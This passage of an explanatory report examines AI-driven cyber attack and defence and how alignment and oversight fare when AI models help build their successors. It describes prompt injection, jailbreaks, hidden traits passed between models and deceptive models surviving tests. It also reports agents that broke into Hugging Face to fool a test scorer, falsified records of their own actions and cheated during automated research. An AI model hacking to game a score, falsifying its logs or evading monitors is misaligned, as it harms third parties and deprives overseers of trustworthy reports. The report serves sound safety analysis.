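Anthropic counts 629 patches for the 5,087 flaws it has reported, or 12%. Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger, or about 4%. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic withholds details until the private disclosure period ends and updates the ledger in batches. But between Garrity's counts in September and November, the dashboard's total rose by 208 and the ledger's by only 15, and Anthropic has not explained the difference.

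Infosecurity Magazine compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a fix rate of about 0.6%. This makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because nobody has told them about most of the candidates and many of the reports are recent.

Even so, most reported flaws remain open. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. It said high- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs reported to them, so the average presumably leaves out the slow cases.

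Companies that fix their own code patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview, so model strength cannot explain the difference. Anthropic attributes it to these customers being able to change their code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

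Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft credits AI bug-hunting for the volume, but Hackaday points out that its customers' administrators then have to test and install all these fixes.

Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. Customers get the patch sooner but have to test it themselves. The backwards report at curl shows why this could go wrong.

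AI has not removed much of the work of writing patches either. Many of curl's 45 reports included a patch, and a few of those patches were almost exactly right. More often, someone had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the problems were still open when Stenberg wrote his post, and he said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

Money for maintainers would help. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and technology companies to help maintainers sort and fix the reports, according to the Atlantic Council. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for human labour, that would pay for about 83,000 hours. If each report took a working day to evaluate, evaluating about 10,000 reports, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's candidates, would use up the grants and would leave no money for patches.

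### Preventing flaws

Having fewer flaws to patch would be better. In its launch announcement for Glasswing, Anthropic predicted that AI would help people produce new software with far fewer security bugs. One approach is to have agents rewrite old programs in a language such as Rust, which rules out many memory errors, including the kind Claude found in OpenSC.

AI agents have already rewritten curl, turning 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a few weeks, reportedly for $8,600. Stenberg, who leads curl, doubts that switching to Rust would have helped much. He estimates that a language like Rust would have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026. The rewrite also lacks about 200 bug fixes that curl's developers made to the original in those same weeks.

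He is obviously attached to the code he has maintained for 30 years, and the 17% figure may be too low for programs with more memory errors. But his figures suggest that a rewrite, however easy, removes only some kinds of mistakes, and that whoever owns the new version has to keep fixing it.

### Protecting AI systems and the companies that build them

AI companies use similar tools on their own code. Anthropic's automated reviewer looks for security flaws as well as ordinary bugs. Based on a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

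That test covers only bugs that had already caused trouble, and not all of them were security flaws. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer raises, which matters given curl's experience. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024. If each line were as likely as before to contain a bug, catching a third of the bugs would still leave more than five times as many as in 2024 (8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3). The reviewer helps Anthropic cope with the extra code, but it doesn't by itself make the codebase safer than it was.

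Companies also use AI to build classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and block the ones that could help someone do harm. Training a classifier takes many examples of harmful and harmless text, but real harmful requests are rare. So developers write rules for what to allow and forbid, and a large model generates examples of both in many styles and languages.

The harmless examples used to train a classifier matter as much as the harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Training it on generated examples that look dangerous but aren't, such as a chemistry student's homework, can help reduce these errors.

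Automated red-teaming looks for weaknesses in the AI system itself. One model writes attacks, the target model responds, and a judge decides which attacks worked. Developers then train the target to resist those attacks. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to try to make the agent follow them.

Training AI agents on more attacks doesn't always make them more secure. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained agents on a larger collection of prompt injections. In three of four tests, the agents became easier to hijack, according to Help Net Security. The article's headline suggests this may be because an automated red team can find the same attack thousands of times. If so, developers should count how many different attacks it has found rather than the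 total.

### Is it a loop?

Each new model makes these tools better, but this forms a loop only if the security work also helps produce the next model, or at least the next generation of defences. Security work could contribute to AI progress through training data, safer infrastructure and the transfer of coding skill.

The strongest evidence is for general coding skill carrying over to security. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Finding previously unknown flaws is harder. On the same benchmark's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 did so about 2% of the time and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, about 5%. Mozilla's tenfold increase between two models is evidence from real software, although its engineers may also have searched harder with the newer one. These results don't isolate the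 effect of coding skill, since companies may also train their models specifically on security tasks. Still, making AI better at coding will probably make it better at security too.

Confirmed flaws and their fixes could also become training data. A model could practise writing patches through reinforcement learning, with a scorer checking whether the input that triggered the flaw still causes a failure and whether the program's other tests still pass. The raw material already exists, since Anthropic's firms have confirmed about 6,000 findings and its partners report many more.

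It is much less clear whether companies use it this way. None of Anthropic's accounts of Glasswing describes training a later model on the results. Reproducing a crash also doesn't show whether it is a vulnerability. A model trained on the scanner's labels for curl's 45 reports would learn to call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. It would need the maintainers' verdicts, which take human time, so the bottleneck in reviewing flaws would also limit the training data. The prompt-injection experiment tested something similar by training a defence on previously collected attacks, and it mostly backfired.

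Safer infrastructure could keep AI research from being interrupted. An intruder in a company's training systems might force it to stop work for weeks. A company that trusted its security might also let agents run with fewer restrictions. AISI has used the method to search for misconfigurations in its own research platform, but that doesn't show that research went any faster afterwards. In the closest published case, Claude diagnosed crashing training jobs at Anthropic, but the crashes were caused by a fault rather than an attack. A company could test the connection by tracking whether it loses fewer days of research to security problems as its tools improve.

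## Do AI-built defences keep pace with AI-built attacks?

An agent that finds a flaw for a maintainer to fix has also done much of an attacker's work. To confirm the flaw in OpenSC, for example, a tester needs text long enough to overwrite adjacent memory, and an attacker would start from the same text. The defender then has to write a patch, test it and get every user to install it, while the attacker has to turn the failure into an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to take control or steal something) and find one user who hasn't installed the patch. Which side gains from a better model therefore depends on who has it first and how quickly each side acts.

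### How fast attack skills are growing

AISI tracks these skills with a time horizon like METR's, but it uses security tasks, such as breaking into a website, and an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from less than threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

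AISI's tasks can't show where Mythos Preview would start to fail, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all six on every attempt. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep old and new models comparable, so its results understate what recent models can do.

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into, test longer attacks. One called The Last Ones has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In April, according to AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May and also finished a second range, Cooling Tower.

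AISI had planted flaws in both ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range, with stronger security and no planted route in.

| Range | Month in 2026 | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
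| Cooling Tower | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the Zero Energy counts, which leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

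Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

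The setup error probably matters less than the missing security team. Real attackers often get inside with a stolen password or a deceptive email, which would give a model a similar starting point. But a competent team would have many chances to notice a model that experiments on its network for 15 hours, and Zero Energy didn't test whether the Astra models could avoid detection.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

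In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model reaches this level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In another test, OpenAI gave Astra 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported.

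Results were more mixed in a test that Irregular, an outside security company, worked on with OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's published examples also cover only one browser and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" systems. The examples therefore justify the designation as a precaution better than they show that Astra literally meets that condition.

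However, Irregular's result doesn't mean the hardest targets will stay safe for long. Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled hard but only 30% of those labelled medium, so the labels are a poor guide to which challenges a model can solve.

### Giving defenders the model first

AI companies try to give defenders an advantage by giving them early access to these skills. Anthropic did so through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak with two levels of access. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and Daybreak Red, which organisations must request separately, is for advanced vulnerability research and building exploits to confirm that flaws are real. A small group of testers got access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and Daybreak Blue users were due to follow.

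Everyone else gets a version that should refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting help within eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but refusals alone would still not stop a patient attacker. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts risky ones.

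The restrictions also hinder defenders, because a request to exploit a flaw looks much the same whoever sends it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its limits will prevent some legitimate security work. In August the company gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Many of them had faced frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

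Vetting more organisations would help more defenders but also make it more likely that an attacker passes. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues against both unrestricted release and confining these abilities to a few selected organisations. It offers $1 billion of support to water companies, electricity grids and local governments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* explains that this support is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants organisations to use within six months. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that such organisations have long lacked staff and time as well as money. The programme includes training and technical support, but organisations can't use credit for a model to pay someone to replace an old control system.

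### How long the head start lasts

A head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model without the safeguards. They may get one when a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can then withdraw the model or monitor how people use it, and users can often train it to stop refusing requests.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It also estimates that a range run of 100 million tokens costs $85 with Opus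 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The lag between closed and open models could be longer for complete attacks. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI warns that open models may take longer to match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

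For many defenders, though, the head start is shorter than the lag. AISI measures the lag from one model's release to another's, but defenders can start only once they have access. Attackers can also jailbreak a closed model before any open one catches up. Four to seven months is best treated as a rough upper limit for organisations that got access on the first day. For Astra, released in September 2026, that limit falls between January and April 2027. Haigh likewise expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027.

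### Can organisations patch in time?

Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious open-source flaw at two weeks. If a patch takes that long, users have about 15 weeks of the four months left to install it, which should be plenty.

However, about seven in eight of all the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still open on 2 November. That was almost seven months after Glasswing began, close to the upper end of AISI's range. Maintainers had patched roughly 100 a month since September. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take more than three and a half years.

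The backlog exaggerates the danger somewhat, because it includes recent reports and probably many ordinary bugs. Companies that own their code, such as Claude Security's customers, also patch much faster. But for open-source software, the backlog is a better guide than the two-week average.

A patch also starts a second race, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and a model can then help write the exploit. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a newer test with 20 recent flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test.

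Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need five days to write an exploit after a patch comes out and that a company takes 30 days to install the patch. The company is exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises only to 29 days. If the company also cuts its time to two days, the exposure falls to one day. Once exploits take a day, the length of exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly defenders install patches, which helps explain why the NCSC tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Many will find this advice hard to follow, since installing an update without testing it can break the systems they depend on.

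### The case for the defenders

Optimists argue that defenders have advantages that should matter more as AI gets cheaper. Defenders own the code, so they can read it, change it and search it before release, while attackers often see only the finished program. A program also has a finite number of flaws, so if defenders find and fix them faster than developers add new ones, attackers should eventually run out. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* makes part of this argument when it says that AI lets defenders fix weaknesses that have built up for years.

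Organisations can patch software faster when they own the code. But hospitals and water companies mostly run software that others wrote, so they have to wait for the supplier to patch it. If the supplier has gone out of business, they may never get a patch.

The evidence is mixed on whether software is running out of flaws to find. Anthropic's scanner found only a few minor vulnerabilities in curl, which suggests that decades of searching had removed most of the dangerous ones. But curl's developers confirmed dozens of vulnerabilities in 2026, so many were still left. The tenfold increase in flaws Mozilla found in Firefox suggests that, as in the apple-picking model, a new AI model can find flaws that the last one couldn't, so even if the supply of flaws is finite, it may be far from exhausted.

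New code also adds to the stock of flaws. Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year to a program and fix half of all its flaws at the end of each year. The total settles at 200 just before each round of fixes. If agents write eight times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, it settles at 1,600. Even if the developers found and fixed every flaw at the end of each year, up to 800 would build up before the next search. Searching code before release would avoid this, so it may be the defenders' most valuable advantage. How much they need it depends on how many flaws AI-written code contains per line, which counts of merged code, such as Anthropic's, don't measure.

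### The case for the attackers

Pessimists mostly accept that defenders could eventually win, but they expect a dangerous transition. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blames organisations that spent decades "doing tech on the cheap", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He said in November that incidents could rise to an unprecedented level because AI can find and exploit these old weaknesses on a huge scale, not because it has invented new ways to attack.

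The NCSC's own figures support him on the old weaknesses. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attackers exploiting an internet-facing application, sending deceptive emails, misusing real accounts or exploiting remote-access services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Patching does little against a stolen password. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes how the company's agents combined unknown flaws with leaked login details to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

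Zero Energy weakens Horne's other claim. A month after his speech, AISI reported that the Astra models had done original research and devised new techniques to get past hardened services. Few attackers will need such techniques while easier targets exist, but organisations that have fixed the familiar weaknesses can no longer assume that AI will try only familiar attacks.

Attackers also need only one way in. If a company has 50 exposed systems and each has a 95% chance of being up to date, the chance that at least one is out of date is about 92%. That figure overstates the danger where a single flaw isn't enough to reach anything valuable, so separating networks and limiting what each account can do still help when patching is slow. The NCSC advises taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, which doesn't require AI.

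The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a well-written email to a fully automated break-in, so these cases don't show that attackers have overtaken defenders. But the backlog of unfixed flaws and the age of many systems make the pessimists' case stronger than the optimists' for the next year or two.

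### If someone steals the model

Defenders would lose this head start if attackers stole the weights of a closed model instead of waiting for an open-weight one. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need expensive chips to run it, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could get them. As with an open model, the developer could not recall the copy or monitor its use. The theft might also go unnoticed, so defenders might not know that their head start had ended.

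Stolen research methods would be less useful at first, because the thief would have to train a model, but they would also help with every later model. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a rival whose methods are six months out of date needs about 1.7 times as much computing power to train an equally capable model. At the tenfold rate that Ho guessed, it needs about 3.2 times as much. Stealing the methods would remove that disadvantage until the leading company improved them again.

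OpenAI's protections for Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption protects a stored copy, but the company normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so it also has to secure the machines that run it. Brockman says the agents in the Hugging Face incident also penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though this doesn't mean they could have taken the weights. Zero Energy also had the models seize control of a company's research network, so models may soon be able to help steal their successors.

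### When AI development itself speeds up

Faster AI development could shorten the head start even without a theft. In 2025, open models were about eight months behind, and AISI estimated that the task horizon doubled every eight months, so they were about one doubling behind. In 2026, the lag was about five and a half months and the doubling time was 4.7 months, which put them about 1.2 doublings behind. The two estimates are rough and cover overlapping periods, but they suggest that open models may stay roughly the same number of doublings behind even as the lag in months shrinks. If so, halving the 4.7-month doubling time would cut the head start to less than three months.

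If the lag instead stayed at five and a half months, defenders would have as much time as before and a better tool. The closed model could handle tasks about five times as long as the open one could, up from just over twice as long. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether open-weight developers can speed up as well, and a company that automates its own research may not share what makes it faster.

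If AI helps build better AI, new models would arrive more often. Suppose an organisation needs four months to fix the flaws each new model finds. It can keep up if models arrive every six months, but if they arrive every three, it falls another month behind with each one, unless AI also speeds up the reviewing, testing and installing of fixes that people do now.

A faster research loop could also widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. Outside defenders can't test their systems against an unreleased model, but someone who stole it could use it to attack those systems.

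## What happens to alignment and oversight when AI builds its successors?

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so its safety depends on checks inside the company, and AI now does some of them. Older models filter a new model's training text, build its practice tasks and grade its answers. This influences the new model's alignment, which is how far it pursues the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is watching. It also affects oversight, which is people's ability to notice when a model goes wrong and correct it.

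This is one of the questions Anthropic is least certain about. Models might become aligned and capable enough to solve safety problems that people haven't solved. Alternatively, the rare misbehaviour of today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less well understood.

Whether a fault compounds depends on how much of it each model passes on to its successor. Suppose a model cheats on one task in 1,000. The tenth successor would cheat on about 6% of tasks if each new model cheats 1.5 times as often as the last, but on about one task in a million if each cheats half as often.

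### Hidden signals in training data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before, although it never saw the instruction.

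More harmful traits can spread this way too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) cites work in which student models became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. Developers therefore can't rely on removing bad examples. The paper also cites work on production training methods in which filtering out episodes of cheating did not prevent later misalignment.

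However, hidden traits may pass from teacher to student only if both start from the same pretrained model. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a liking for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A company that post-trains several models from one base would meet this condition. If the company instead pretrains a successor from scratch, the successor starts with different parameters, so hidden traits are less likely to carry over.

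Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits. They steered one teacher to cheat in a chess game that a model could win only by hacking it. Students trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to hack 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although the student's training data contained no names and no French. A conditional fault like this is hard to find, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees normal behaviour.

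In both experiments, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which carry more information than the finished text. AI companies have these probabilities for their own models.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too fragile to pass traits between models reliably. They studied it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when these instructions matched the ones from its training, but in only 13% when there were no instructions, compared with about 9% before training.

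*Beyond Owls* also used LoRA to train its students, so its results don't resolve this objection. It is unclear whether traits would spread this way when a company trains all the parameters of its next model.

Even where the effect occurs, the trait weakens as it passes from teacher to student. The chess teacher tried to hack every game, and its students' hacking rate rose about halfway from the untrained model's rate to the teacher's. In a letter-counting experiment, a student picked up about half of its teacher's extra skill. Faults would fade if every generation passed on only half, but these experiments cover a single generation, and a fault that fades in the data could still grow if training rewards it.

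### When models do the grading

A fault can also spread through the reward signal. In one of Askin and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all of its own training text, and a misaligned teacher only supplied the probability that the teacher would have written each token. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than when it trained on text the teacher had written. The models were fairly small, and each student started out identical to its teacher. The teacher also rated every token, which conveys far more information than a single grade for a whole answer.

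Good behaviour spreads in the same way. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models on aligned examples of almost any kind of task, or with an aligned teacher, the misalignment mostly disappeared. This counts against the idea that errors must pile up whenever AI checks AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares that build-up to "a photocopier of a photocopier", based on a theoretical model rather than an experiment. But a company can only correct a misaligned model this way if it knows that the model is misaligned and that the teacher is aligned.

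Testing reduces the number of faulty models, but hidden faults make up a larger share of those that remain. For example, a company might test 100 candidate versions of a model, of which 10 have an obvious fault and 2 others have a hidden one. The tests catch 9 of the obvious faults and neither of the hidden ones, and the company discards the 9 versions that failed. Only 3 of the remaining 91 are faulty, so testing has made the group much safer. But two of those three have hidden faults, and if the company builds its next models from this group, the same tests won't remove them.

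*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates a process like this over many generations. Most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that did well on the tests, and only a combination of several measures improved every outcome. The simulation shows that selection could produce such models, but not that this has happened with real ones.

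### Sabotage, and the break-in at Hugging Face

A model could also plant a fault on purpose, for example by hiding a flaw in the code that trains its successor or reporting that an unsafe successor is safe. This is still conjecture, although companies assess the risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

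There is better evidence about what agents will do to get a good score. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were among tens of thousands that OpenAI was running on a test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

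The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

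The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help the group cheat. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started, but many of the others may never have found where the messages were. Of 533 agents already active there, more than 90% joined.

None of this was an attempt to influence a successor. But an agent that does AI research also works towards a score, and it will sometimes get a task that it can't do honestly. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The false entries it noticed were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than people, but people who oversee agents depend on the same records.

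METR couldn't determine where the behaviour came from. OpenAI, which later paused some of its training, had limited the investigation to what the agents did and why. The investigation therefore didn't cover whether earlier training had rewarded similar cheating, which is the most important question for later models. The investigators also spent only six days at OpenAI, and they had to have AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts.

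### Less time to act on test results

Faster development gives people less time to find and fix such faults. If a new model arrives every six months and a safety evaluation takes two, the company has four months to act on the results before the next model. If models arrive every three months and the evaluation still takes two, the company has only one month. Doubling the pace of development therefore cuts the time to act by three-quarters.

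| Length of the evaluation | Share of a six-month cycle left | Share of a three-month cycle left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 67% |
| 2 months | 67% | 33% |
| 3 months | 50% | None |

Outside reviews already take a month or more. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, a month after the report's date. Its review of another February report, on the risks of automated research, came out on 8 May. By then, Anthropic's partners had been using the more capable Mythos Preview for about a month. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of misbehaving agents could take weeks or months.

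A company can save time by testing a model before its training is finished, running several evaluations at once, or having AI read the results. Tests for faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days are harder to shorten, because each run takes that long and many runs are often needed.

### Can AI speed up safety research too?

If AI also sped up safety research, evaluations and repairs might keep up. After Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The test covered ten known faults, including deception, invented facts, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

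For each fault, five agents running Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on each other's results.

Chen and colleagues designed the score to be hard to game. A method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

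The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on one benchmark per fault that the agents never saw. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations, they reduced the fault in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. But each person had at most eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it benefits from luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

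The agents' cost may matter more than their margin. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the GPUs. Eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Even if people have better ideas on average, a company can afford to test far more ideas from agents than from people.

In a smaller test, Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a successor, an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is probably inflated because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

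A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and no cheating attempt became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The agents at OpenAI had tried much harder to avoid it.

### Safety work is harder to score

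People had already built the benchmarks for these ten faults. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research can rely on clear scores much less often than capability research. A developer can run a coding test to see whether a new model is better, but nobody can safely test whether a possibly misaligned model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and have to judge what the results imply about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

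Bowkis and colleagues at AISI examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is safe. They argue that this plan could fail even if no agent sabotages it. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will be the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as using a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

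The agents may also make similar mistakes, because they share parameters and training data. If ten studies each have an independent 10% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that the agents share a blind spot that hides the fault, the chance that all ten studies miss it is at least 5%. Someone who treated the ten studies as independent would be far too confident, even if each study reported its own uncertainty correctly.

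Human researchers also make correlated mistakes, but in most sciences later experiments expose them. Alignment researchers might discover theirs only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

Safety research could therefore fall behind even if AI helps with it a great deal. If half of it is easy to score and goes four times faster with AI, while the other half goes no faster, then by Amdahl's law safety research as a whole goes 1.6 times faster. If capability research goes twice as fast, the gap between them grows. Chen and colleagues share this concern because they expect automated safety work to slow as the remaining faults take longer to observe, while capability researchers keep getting quick feedback.

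Conitzer favours using AI to help with alignment research but doubts that people should ever hand it over completely. He thinks that fully automating it "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the automated researcher would be the last piece of alignment work that people did. They would have to get it right without knowing what problems it would face, and agents can't improve a score for a fault that nobody has thought to measure. He points out that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in just the past two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them.

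### Keeping people as partners

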